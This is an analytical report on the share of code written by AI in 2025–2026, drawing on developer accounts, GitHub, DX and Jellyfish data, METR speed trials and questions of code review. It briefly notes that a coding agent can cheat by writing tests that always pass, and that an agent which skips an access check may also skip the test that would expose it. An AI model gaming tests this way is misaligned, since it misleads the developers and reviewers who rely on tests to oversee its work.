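Most of these figures come from companies that sell AI coding tools. Simon Willison noted in September 2025 that the 90 percent claim had come mainly from people selling such tools, but that he was now hearing it from more credible people. Willison (2025), *Armin Ronacher*, gives the example of Ronacher, the programmer who created Flask, a popular open-source framework for building websites in Python. Ronacher estimated that AI had written more than 90 percent of an infrastructure component he had started at a new company. His estimate covered only that component, and he did not say what unit he used to measure it.

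Ronacher also explained why he could not leave the agent unsupervised. He had asked it for a rate limiter, which stops any one user from sending too many requests at once. The result worked, but it stored its data badly and lacked "jitter", small random delays that keep many programs from retrying at the same moment. A developer who knows rate limiters can fix these problems easily, but one who doesn't may see the code pass a simple test and discover them only when the service is busy. All of that code counts as AI-written, including the parts that were safe only because Ronacher knew what to ask for.

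Several other developers date the change to the following months. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay by a programmer of almost four decades, places the writer's last typed line of code in late 2025 and gives much of the credit to Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, released that November. Cherny's two months without typing code began at about the same time. A developer at the hosting company exe.dev waited for the next round of models and then, in February 2026, made a rule against typing code. If an agent got stuck, the developer had to work out what it was missing instead of finishing the job by hand.

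Elio Capella Sánchez, a developer at Filestage, which makes software for reviewing and approving content, stopped writing code after 18 years of doing it every day. In Capella Sánchez (2026), *Writing code by hand is over, forever*, he gives figures for his team's output rather than the share of code written by AI. The team went from about 200 merged pull requests a month to about 300, with no increase in bug reports. He says the changes have also become bigger, so the count probably understates the growth in code.

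*I don't write code anymore* (McCreary, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a developer stops writing code by hand. Jason McCreary, who had written code for 25 years, describes four stages. In late 2025 he let AI write only tedious snippets, at first outside the project, and checked every line. In early 2026 he wrote the tests himself, including ones for cases where the program should fail, and told the AI to write code that passed them. By spring the AI was writing the tests too. McCreary still reviewed them, read each pull request before merging it, and spent a lot of effort making the code look like his own, but by summer he had stopped reading the code.

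The share of his code written by AI would have reflected only part of this change. It could not have come near 100 percent in the second stage, because he was still typing the tests, which are also code. It could have done so in the third. In the fourth stage he stopped reviewing the code, which was perhaps the largest change in how he worked but would hardly have changed the percentage.

McCreary thinks the last step follows from the others, because a person who insists on reading everything holds up an AI that writes faster than anyone can read. He relies on automated checks and on further agents that look for holes in the code and the tests. His main examples are two tools for testing programs in the language PHP, one of which he built on a four-hour flight. A fault in a testing tool can waste developers' time, but is less likely than a faulty rate limiter to bring down a service customers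 are using. This may explain some of the difference between him and Ronacher, though the models also improved a great deal in the thirteen months between their posts.

Grigory Sapunov's November 2026 statement is the most like Dohmke's, because it covers a company as well as one person. *Nobody here writes code by hand any more* (Sapunov, 2026), whose title is its main claim, describes how a year of AI changed his own code and that of his translation technology company. He gives no percentage, but if nobody types code, AI must write close to 100 percent of new code. In 2017, Sapunov argued in the Russian edition of Forbes that AI would automate data scientists' work first and programmers' next, starting with routine jobs such as connecting one service to another. He now says this came true, give or take a few years.

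These accounts answer Willison's objection about people with tools to sell, but they don't show how common the practice is, because developers who have stopped typing code are more likely to write about their experience than those who still type half of it.

### What the high figures have in common

Many of the figures of 90 percent or more come from new projects. Ronacher's component, OpenAI's product and McCreary's testing tools all started with no old code for an agent to misunderstand. Many young companies in 2025 also started without old code. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95 percent of the code at about a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 group. Old projects can also have high shares, but Google's figure of 75 percent is lower and came later.

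Nearly all the individual accounts come from experts. Ronacher, McCreary and Capella Sánchez had each spent many years writing code by hand and could recognise or repair a bad result. The teams with the highest figures also tend to be small, or single teams within a larger company. A small team can quickly agree to stop writing code by hand, whereas a figure for all of Google averages over thousands of engineers with different habits and different code.

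Tests matter more as people read less of the code. StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to computer systems, set up an AI team in July 2025 with a rule against hand-written software, so the team immediately needed another way to know that the code worked. Willison pointed out that having agents write the tests was not enough, because an agent can cheat by writing a test that always passes. McCreary quotes the veteran programmer Robert Martin, known as Uncle Bob, who reads none of his agents' code and relies instead on many kinds of tests and quality measures.

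Money seems to be less important. Anthropic and OpenAI make the models their engineers use, and Cherny's 27 pull requests in a day would be expensive for an outsider. But Filestage gives each developer only $20 a month to spend on a tool of their choice. A large budget probably has more effect on how many agents a person can run at once than on whether they still type code.

Dohmke's teams fit most of this pattern. Entire is a new company with almost no old code. Its engineers build tools for agents, so they know the agents' weaknesses and have the same reason as the Claude Code team to use them for everything. Agents on its platform score each change, which suggests that the company takes automated checking seriously, though it doesn't prove that the company tests its own code thoroughly. By November 2026 a share above 90 percent was no longer remarkable for such a team. Ronacher had reported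 the same for his component fourteen months earlier, using much weaker models.

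## Counts across many repositories and companies

Unlike Dohmke's teams, most programmers do not work for a new company that sells tools for agents. Judging how typical his teams are requires counts that also cover banks, hobby projects and old programs. The largest such count comes from GitHub, which Dohmke used to run. In September 2026, agents started more than 40 percent of the pull requests on its site.

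### Pull requests on GitHub

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly report on site activity, came out on 28 October. Its totals generally include private repositories, which outsiders cannot see. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents started 17 percent of pull requests in March. Over the next six months, the number of pull requests started by agents grew about sixfold, to 110 million. Activity picked up around June. GitHub mentioned better models, better agent tools and the spread of cloud agents, but did not credit any one of them with the increase.

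If 110 million was a little over 40 percent of September's pull requests, the total was somewhat under 275 million, compared with about 108 million in March. Pull requests in which GitHub detected no agent therefore also increased, from roughly 90 million to as many as 165 million. New users may account for some of that growth, but people can't have become that much faster at writing code by hand in six months, so AI probably wrote a good deal of the code in those pull requests too.

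GitHub treats the 40 percent as a minimum because it includes only agents that the company can detect. Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the figure measures first drafts, not lines of code. A pull request that an agent drafts still counts as the agent's even if a developer then rewrites half of it. A change presumably doesn't count if a developer starts it by typing ten lines and an agent adds 500. The figure also excludes code completion.

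The figure also doesn't measure how much code the pull requests contain. About 87 percent of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79 percent of the others. This suggests that agents' changes are somewhat larger, although a change to several files can be shorter than a change to one. If they are larger, agents' share of the lines would be higher than their share of the pull requests.

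Some code never goes through a pull request. In the year to September, GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits and 1.3 billion merged pull requests, or about 26 commits per merge. Few pull requests contain that many commits, so much of the code on the site must reach its repository directly, as it often does when someone works alone.

A share for the whole site also gives more weight to the repositories that produce the most. Among repositories created during the year, GitHub found that those with an agent configuration file, which holds standing instructions for an agent, averaged eight times as many commits as those without. GitHub does not claim that the file caused the difference. If one new repository in ten had such a file, those repositories would produce 47 percent of all commits to new repositories. The typical repository could then have a much lower AI share than the site as a whole.

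Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, gave a higher figure in his talk "The state of the tech industry in 2026". According to Van Eyck (2026), in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026*, Orosz said that agents' pull requests on GitHub had grown ninefold in eight months and had overtaken people's in August. That growth fits GitHub's data, as both imply an increase of about a third each month. His claim that agents had overtaken people by August is harder to reconcile with GitHub's figure of just over 40 percent for agents' share in September. They could both be right if many of the other pull requests came from older automatic programs, such as those that update libraries. Otherwise GitHub's figure is safer, because the company can see all the activity on its own site.

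### Public repositories

Outsiders have to rely on the marks that agents leave in public. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found such marks on 32.5 percent of a sample of public pull requests up to 27 September. For one week in late October, it counted about 2.1 million marked pull requests, three-quarters of them from Claude Code. That rate would give about 9 million a month, less than a tenth of GitHub's 110 million, so most of the agents' pull requests are presumably in private repositories or carry no public mark. Claude Code's lead may also be smaller than it looks. Amplifying points out that an agent that signs everything seems much more popular than an equally popular one that rarely signs.

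The share varies a lot by programming language. Amplifying's *Languages* reports marks on 30.6 percent of pull requests in Swift, which developers use mainly for iPhone and Mac apps, but on 9 percent in Java, which many large companies used for their older systems. The average over 32 languages was 19.4 percent. Amplifying's other count found 32.5 percent, so the choice of repositories and dates makes a big difference even when the same organisation does the counting.

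Agents have a smaller share in the open-source code that other programs depend on. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories of such code and counts pull requests that name an agent as co-author. Their share rose from 2 percent in October 2025 to 10 percent in May 2026.

*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers a narrower group, the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the packages that the most other software relies on. It counts commits that contain any of four kinds of explicit statement that AI was involved. Their share rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found a share of less than 1 percent in fifteen large projects during the first half of 2026, compared with 4.13 percent across the 5,682 repositories in the same period. He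 searched for only two kinds of statement, which may explain part of the gap.

These low shares could plausibly mean that the maintainers of important packages use AI less, or that they disclose it less. They may use it less because a mistake in a package that thousands of programs use can do a lot of damage, and because they have strong habits and a lot of old code. Some may remove an agent's name because they expect other people to object.

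Configuration files reveal some agent use that commit messages don't. *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026) reports that the number of stored AGENTS.md files, one common type, rose from zero to 134,810 between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code's configuration files reached 888,177. A team that keeps such a file has at least tried an agent, though the file doesn't show how much code the agent wrote.

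Robbes and colleagues combined several kinds of trace in a study of 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22 and 29 percent had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. Because this is a share of projects, one in which an agent wrote a single small fix can count as much as one in which it wrote everything. *Agentic Very Much* (2026) summarises a follow-up study of new projects, which found that nearly half had adopted agents, more than twice the earlier rate. The follow-up took place six months later, so some of the increase comes from the passage of time and not from the projects being new. The researchers also saw strong signs that their method still missed a significant part of what agents did.

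#### How many pull requests projects accept

Counts of opened pull requests include those that projects later reject. AI World found that the ratio of rejected to accepted pull requests fell while agents' share was growing, and took this as a sign that the agents' contributions were not necessarily of lower quality.

That is reasonable but weak evidence. Developers may have learned which tasks to give an agent, or may discard its bad attempts before anyone else sees them. Amplifying warns that merge rates also include people who merge their own work in repositories where they are the only developer. If one person requests a change from an agent and then merges it, the merge shows only that the person was satisfied. The maintainers of a widely used package might not have accepted the same change.

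### A classifier's estimate for 2024

Before agents became common, developers used AI mostly through code completion and chatbots, which leave no marks in a repository. Simone Daniotti and colleagues (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2025) therefore trained a classifier to recognise functions written with substantial AI help, and ran it on more than 80 million contributions to open-source Python projects on GitHub. They estimated that by December 2024, AI wrote 30.1 percent of the Python functions from contributors in the United States.

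The estimates for other countries were lower: 24.3 percent in Germany, 23.2 percent in France, 21.6 percent in India, 15.4 percent in Russia and 11.7 percent in China. Daniotti and colleagues used the same unit and classifier for every country, so these differences are probably real. The main doubt is whether the classifier was equally good at recognising code from the different models that people in each country used.

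The study also compared developers with themselves over time, so that differences in productivity between people would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Moving to 30 percent AI use was associated with a 2.4 percent rise in commits per quarter, or about two more for a developer who used to make 100. The effect is small, although commits are a crude measure of output and the tools of 2024 were far weaker than today's.

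The 30.1 percent for the end of 2024 is higher than the average developers reported in a large company survey a year later. AI use is very unlikely to have fallen in between, so the more likely reasons are that AI was especially good at Python, open-source contributors adopted it faster, and the classifier counted as AI-written some code that developers would have called their own.

### Averages across companies

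Company data are closer to Dohmke's statement because they concern merged code, much of it in commercial products. DX sells software for measuring engineering teams' work and collects data from its customers. Its *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 companies and reports that AI wrote an average of 24 percent of the code in the last quarter of 2025, 34 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and 52.7 percent between April and June 2026.

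DX's earlier reports gave somewhat different numbers for those two quarters. *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* gave 22 percent and *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* gave 27.4 percent, so the sample or the calculation must have changed. Either way, the average rose by at least 18 percentage points in one quarter.

DX gets these figures by asking developers how much of their merged code AI wrote. Code that a person has largely rewritten doesn't count, so the definition is narrower than the one used here. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) interprets the answers as estimates of how much coding work developers hand to AI, assuming that people remember how often they ask for help better than how many lines they get. Developers may guess too low if their agents work unattended, or too high if their managers reward AI use.

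*The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports a similar result from another survey, the open State of AI 2026. The 7,258 web developers who answered said that, on average, AI generated 56 percent of their code, up from 28 percent a year before. People who choose to fill in a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than most. Still, two different groups reported a little over half at about the same time, so the true average is unlikely to have been near 90 percent in the spring of 2026.

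More than 90 percent of developers at the companies in DX's study had adopted AI tools by early 2026, but this figure measures adoption rather than the share of code written by AI. A developer who asks an agent one question a week can be included while typing nearly all their code by hand.

An average of 52.7 percent could come from developers who all have AI write about half of their code, or from a group in which half are at 95 percent and the other half at 10 percent. If it is a simple average over developers, at most 59 percent of them could have been at 90 percent or above, and only if the rest used no AI. DX acknowledges that its company averages hide differences between teams, so many companies in the sample quite possibly have a team like Dohmke's.

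### The heaviest users and the median company

The median company in DX's June data had an AI share of about 50 percent, whether small or large, so Entire's small size alone doesn't explain its high share. Daily AI use didn't explain much either, at least early in the year. In daily.dev's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at 30%* (2026), a summary of DX's first-quarter data, daily users reported 30.8 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for everyone. By then some developers had already made rules against typing code. They differed from ordinary daily users much more in what they asked AI to do than in how often they asked.

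Jellyfish, another company that measures engineering work, published data in August 2026 on 99 million pull requests from more than 1,300 companies. It counts a pull request as an agent's if an agent's account opened it or made any of its commits. By this measure, agents were responsible for 48 percent of pull requests at the companies that used them most, far below 90 percent. One likely reason for the gap is that developers often submit an agent's work under their own names.

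Jellyfish also measures the share of merged lines that AI helped to write. In a Jellyfish study of more than 700 companies, reported in Briefly's *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output*, 64 percent of the companies produced most of their code with AI assistance. In the other 36 percent, AI assisted with at most half of the code, so it could not have written most of it.

Spending varies even more than use. In Jellyfish's August data, the top users each cost their companies $813 a month, and the heaviest users consumed at least ten times as much as the median developer. Van Eyck contrasts these users with the median company, which pays $12 per seat according to the State of AI Report, another industry study. He concludes that most of the industry is barely using these tools.

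That goes too far. He also cites a Stack Overflow survey of about 30,000 people in which 55 percent of developers used AI for at least two hours a day. The median company in DX's data reported that AI wrote half of its code. Developers may use AI heavily even when the price per seat is low, as at Filestage, because some subscriptions cost little and some developers pay for their own.

### Why the figures range from 5 to 90 percent

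| Source | Sample and date | Unit | How it identifies AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who is using AI to code?* | US contributors to open-source Python, December 2024 | Functions | Classifier | 30.1 percent |
| AI World | 1 million open-source repositories, May 2026 | Pull requests | Agent named as co-author | 10 percent |
| *The Hype Meets the Data* | 7,258 web developers, 2026 | Code | Developers' estimates | 56 percent |
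| DX | Over 500 companies, April to June 2026 | Merged code | Developers' estimates | 52.7 percent |
| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* | 5,682 repositories, July 2026 | Commits | Explicit statements | 5.32 percent |
| Jellyfish | Heaviest users among over 1,300 companies, August 2026 | Pull requests | Agent's account opened it or made a commit | 48 percent |
| Amplifying | Sample of public pull requests, to 27 September 2026 | Pull requests | Public marks | 32.5 percent |
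| GitHub | Public and private repositories, September 2026 | Pull requests | Detectable agent wrote the first draft | Over 40 percent |

Dohmke's figure is about 50 percentage points above GitHub's. In principle, the choice of unit could explain the whole gap. In the one-week example, AI's share of the invented team's code was 90 percent when counted by merged lines and 40 percent when the same code was counted by pull requests. Jellyfish's 48 percent for the heaviest users suggests that real teams can show a similar pattern.

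How much the unit explains in practice depends on the pull requests that GitHub does not attribute to agents. Suppose that all pull requests are the same size and that agents write all the code in the ones they start. Then, for the site as a whole:

AI share of code = 0.40 + 0.60 × AI share in the other pull requests

For the result to be 90 percent, AI would have to write 83 percent of the code in pull requests where GitHub detected no agent. That seems too high for a site full of old projects and occasional users. If AI wrote 20 percent of the code in those pull requests, the result would be 52 percent, close to DX's average.

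If DX's average is the typical share, about 12 of the 50 points would come from counting pull requests instead of code, and about 38 from differences between Dohmke's teams and typical ones. But DX's figure is from the spring, GitHub's is from September and Dohmke's is from November. If the typical share had reached 70 percent by the autumn, which is possible after a rise of 18 points in one quarter, about 30 points would come from the counting method and 20 from the teams. It isn't clear from the data which split is closer, because DX relies on developers' estimates and its customers are not a random sample of GitHub's users.

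Part of the gap is certainly real, however, because AI shares also differ widely between groups that the same people measured in the same way. The share of marked pull requests was more than three times as high in Swift projects as in Java projects. In the smaller Jellyfish study, over a third of the companies were at or below 50 percent even by a generous definition, and changing the unit would not bring them level with a team at 90 percent.

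Dohmke's teams were therefore well ahead of the typical company in the spring of 2026, and probably still were in November, by a smaller margin. It is unknown whether one team in three or one in thirty uses AI for that much of its code. Finding out would require a count of merged lines like the one on Anthropic's dashboard, but covering every agent, for a random sample of teams in the same month.

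## Trials of how much faster developers work

If AI writes 90 percent of a team's code, people write the remaining tenth. That would make the team ten times as productive only if its developers did nothing but write code and spent no time on the code AI wrote.

### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose that writing code takes up 30 percent of a developer's time and that AI removes 90 percent of that. In a 40-hour week, 12 hours of writing shrink to 1.2, while the other 28 hours of planning, testing, meetings and code review stay as they were. The week's work now takes 29.2 hours, or 73 percent of the time, so the developer works 1.37 times as fast. If checking the AI's code adds back 10 percent of the original time, or four hours, the gain falls to 1.20 times. In general:

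speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − writing share × part removed + added checking)

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer design, speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part originally took.

| What AI does | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 90 percent of the writing, but adds 10 percent for checking | 83 percent | 1.20 times |
| Removes 90 percent of the writing | 73 percent | 1.37 times |
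| Removes all of the writing | 70 percent | 1.43 times |
| Removes 90 percent of the writing and half of everything else | 38 percent | 2.6 times |
| Removes 90 percent of all the work | 10 percent | 10 times |

The 30 percent is an assumption. A developer who spends 60 percent of the week writing code would gain more, working about 2.2 times as fast if no extra checking were needed. But even that developer can't get close to working ten times as fast unless agents also take over most of the planning, testing and review.

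The AI share also doesn't measure how much writing time AI saves. A developer may spend an hour explaining to the AI a function that would have taken 40 minutes to type. And as the example of one team's week showed, some AI-written code adds to what people used to type, so it saves them no time.

Running several agents at once can raise output further, because the developer no longer has to wait for each one. Suppose a feature takes ten hours by hand, or three hours of an agent's work plus one hour of the developer's time for instructions and checking. With one agent, the developer finishes a feature every four hours, 2.5 times as fast as by hand. With four agents working in rotation, the developer finishes one every hour, ten times as fast. A fifth agent would add nothing, because the developer's time is already full. If each feature took three hours of the developer's time, the gain could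 never exceed 3.3 times, however many agents were running.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known experiment on developers' speed found that AI slowed them down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, so they had little in common with a new company's product.

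Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were defined before the draw, developers could not make AI look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including any corrections after code review.

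The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Those tasks took 19 percent longer than the others (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a 39 percent cut and machine learning researchers a 38 percent cut.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9 percent of their time, close to the 10 percent assumed for checking in the calculation above, and waiting took 4 percent. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may partly explain why it felt faster.

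A company that counted lines of code would have recorded a gain in the same trial, even though tasks took longer. When developers could use AI, they produced 47 percent more lines per hour of forecast time. They also took 19 percent longer, so they produced roughly 24 percent more lines per hour actually worked.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to developers in general. They found evidence that the developers' long experience with the projects contributed to it, as did the projects' size and complexity. A person who knows a program well can often make a change faster than they can explain it. The trial is strong evidence about experienced maintainers using the tools of early 2025 and a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

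### The follow-up and the developers who would not give up AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and less mature projects. Together they completed more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
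|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers, early 2025 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer | 0.84 times |
| 10 returning developers | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer | 1.22 times |
| 47 new developers | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer | 1.04 times |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result would establish a speed-up even if METR had been able to run the experiment as planned. But by then many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer described these as tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

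Suppose a developer has two such jobs and eight smaller ones that take two hours each with or without AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 64 percent. If the developer submits only the eight smaller jobs, the experiment will show no saving. The bias in METR's experiment was probably smaller, since it seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but it would also have led to an underestimate of the saving.

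Other problems made the estimates less reliable. Some developers didn't finish tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI.

METR concluded that its estimates probably understated the benefit of AI. It thought developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much faster. METR carried out the experiment, but developers' refusals to participate made the results hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* incorrectly reported that the refusals had prevented METR from carrying it out.

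People's reluctance to work without AI is some evidence, but not proof, that AI helps them. The developers in the first trial also liked the tools, and they were wrong about the time they saved. But misjudging a two-hour task by 40 minutes is an easier mistake to make than giving up 18 hours on a single job.

### Counting finished work inside companies

Companies can study the effect of AI without asking anyone to give it up, by comparing developers' output before and after they start using it. Most of these studies count merged pull requests. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and a similar GitHub agent early that year, reviews the earlier work. The studies most like it, which used subscription or usage records to identify who had AI, found that merged pull requests increased by between a few percent and over 60 percent.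 Some field experiments that assigned AI at random found a significant increase, and the others found no significant change. In some studies that inferred AI use from traces in repositories, a large early gain faded within a few months.

The largest randomised trial among these sources covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average gain of 26 percent in the trial, concentrated among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. This makes METR's slowdown less surprising, because all of its developers were experienced and knew their projects well.

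In an earlier laboratory experiment, developers with Copilot completed a JavaScript task 55.8 percent faster than those without it. The task was to build a very basic web server, which is easier than most work on a ten-year-old product. Becker and colleagues also pointed out that models had probably seen many similar programs in training.

If a developer spends 30 percent of the week writing code, a 26 percent gain is within the range that the time calculation gives. A 60 percent gain is too large, because removing all of the writing time would give only 43 percent. Developers in a study that found a 60 percent gain may have spent more of their time writing code, about 42 percent if AI removed nine-tenths of the writing time. AI may also have helped with other work, or developers may have split their changes into smaller pull requests, and a count of pull requests doesn't show which of these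 happened.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) has the design most relevant to Dohmke's teams. Like the classifier study of Python code, it compares developers with themselves. It follows them at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI, through a company-wide "2x" mandate, to the point where AI wrote most of their code. It relies on recorded tool use, so it doesn't depend on what developers remember. As the title indicates, review could not keep up with the writing, which we would expect from the arithmetic once AI writes most of the code.

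Better models may not raise output much if writing code no longer takes most of the time. In the 40-hour example, a model that removes 99 percent of the writing instead of 90 percent saves only about one more hour. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports a result of this kind. Most earlier field studies compared working with AI to working without it, so they could not show whether a stronger model made a further difference. A stronger model might also do some of the testing and planning, so one paper does not show that progress in models has stopped mattering.

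### Why results from 2025 have dated

METR measures models' abilities by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, during the first trial, the longest horizon was about an hour. The trial's tasks took two hours on average, so developers were often giving the models work that was too hard for them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had reported a doubling time of around seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the newer rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, roughly the time it can take to recruit developers, run a trial and publish the results.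 The developers in the trial that found a 19 percent slowdown were therefore using far weaker tools than Dohmke's teams had when he spoke to ODSC.

An agent's long time horizon doesn't speed up a developer's work by the same amount. Suppose an agent attempts a task that would take a developer 27 hours, and succeeds half the time. If the developer needs two hours to check the result, and does the task by hand when it's wrong, the average time is 15.5 hours, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The gain is larger on shorter tasks, where the agent fails less often, and a developer might also let the agent try again.

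Models are also better at some parts of the job than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model on coding problems by checking its answers automatically. This is much harder for decisions such as which research direction to pursue or which features a product needs, because nobody may know the right answer for months.

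In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks are misleading even about what models can do on real tasks. He compares estimates based on benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes with 80 percent success. His estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived them from a general index of model ability, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. But a gap that large is unlikely to disappear altogether, and it is a good reason not to treat 27 hours as the length of job that a developer can safely hand over at work. Naam's data still show real-world task lengths growing, but more slowly than the forecasts he criticises predict.

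### Whether writing code was ever the bottleneck

Moritz Plassnig, the chief executive of CloudBees, which sells software for testing and releasing code, thinks that the gains at large companies are small because writing code was never what held them back. In an interview, *Writing Code Was Never the Bottleneck* (Bronsdon, 2026), he described companies that spend tens or even hundreds of millions on AI for their engineers and get a few more pull requests, but not many more finished products. At such companies, building and testing a program can take hours, and a release may wait weeks for security approval. One large bank has given its developers several coding agents, but its policy still requires a person to review every line, so he said the bank can't release code faster than its reviewers can read it.

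The argument combines two kinds of limit. A three-week wait for approval delays each change, but the bank can still release more changes a month if the approvers can handle more at once. A shortage of reviewers, which Plassnig's bank has, is more serious because it caps the number of changes, so writing code faster only makes the queue longer.

Survey results from Plassnig's company support part of his case. In CloudBees' *AI coding tools speed up development but fail to cut costs* (2026), 71 percent of European IT leaders said that AI had made development faster, but 34 percent reported at least an hour of reviewing for every hour saved on writing, which leaves no net time saving. The exact percentages deserve some caution because CloudBees sells products to speed up testing and releases, and the answers are managers' estimates.

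Writing code can hold smaller companies back, so "never" is too strong for them. At Filestage, merged pull requests rose by about half after developers adopted agents. Faster coding could hardly have had that effect if writing code had not been holding the team back. OpenAI's team that typed no code estimated a tenfold saving, though it had also handed its tests and documentation to the agent. Plassnig was talking about large companies and called their situation temporary.

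The main reply to Plassnig is that agents can now do much of the work that comes after writing the code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 model announcement, says that the model can install and test software, troubleshoot problems it sees on a screen and check that a website's features work. In simulations on a computer-use benchmark, it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for an earlier model, and succeeded slightly more often. These are a seller's claims about its own product, but they concern the work that was assumed to be unaffected by AI in the time calculation. If agents also halved the time spent on that work, the gain would rise from 1.37 to 2.6 times.

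Handing one stage of development to AI can also overload the next. In *AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development* (jeremydmiller, 2026), the owner of a small company that makes programming tools describes using AI to write many more automated tests. One of his projects now has 46 sets of checks that run on GitHub's servers. Waiting for those servers has become his main bottleneck, partly because GitHub limits how many he can use at once. He has gone back to running some tests on his own machine. Plassnig expects more companies to run only the tests relevant to a change, as Google and Meta have long done. A shortage of computers is much easier to relieve with money and better software than a shortage of experienced reviewers.

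*A Model of the AI-Native SDLC*, a paper by Develocity, another company that sells testing tools, predicts that deciding what to build will become the bottleneck once checking and release keep pace with coding. Small companies will probably reach that point first. Entire can change its review rules in an afternoon, while a bank may need months to persuade its security and compliance staff. Until they agree, the bank's developers could have AI write 90 percent of their code and still release new features hardly any faster.

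## Who checks the code, and what studies of its quality find

Developers who write a function by hand read it as they type, but they may never see a function that an agent writes. On teams like Dohmke's, people therefore control the code mainly through their instructions to agents, the tests the code has to pass, and code review.

### One change from request to merge

Suppose the web shop's developer asks an agent to let customers save a second delivery address. A person can step in at every stage from the request to the release, but most stages don't require it.

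| Stage | What an agent can do | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Read the task and the standing instructions | Write both |
| Plan | Choose which files to change | Correct or reject the plan |
| Writing | Edit the files and write tests | Watch and interrupt |
| Testing | Run the tests and repair the code | Decide which tests the agent may not touch |
| Review | Comment on the change and fix what other agents find | Read the change, or only the comments |
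| Merge | Merge, if the team's rules allow it | Keep the decision |
| Release | Put the new version into use | Approve it, or go back to the old one |

The request matters more than it did when people typed the code. If it doesn't specify whether customers may save an address in a country the shop doesn't deliver to, the agent will pick an answer. A developer who doesn't read the code may not learn of that choice until a customer complains.

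Some teams let agents do everything except merge the code. Hutchison (2026), in *The Agent That Never Merges*, describes a system at the company Vycari that sorts incoming issues, plans the work and builds it overnight. A person then decides whether to merge the result, and needs more than the code to decide well. Dolezal (2026), in *Git with the times*, gives the example of an agent changing how a service retries failed requests. The diff, which lists the lines added and removed, shows the new retry limit but not the reason for it. To understand the reason, the reviewer needs the agent's instructions and the test results.

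Tests are a weaker safeguard when the agent that wrote the code also wrote them. Entire's product page, *The Git forge for agents*, shows a sample finding in which an export feature skips the access check, so anyone signed in can read other teams' discussions. A test in which a user exports their own discussions would still pass. To catch the flaw, a test has to try the export as a user from outside the team, and an agent that omitted the check may well omit that test too.

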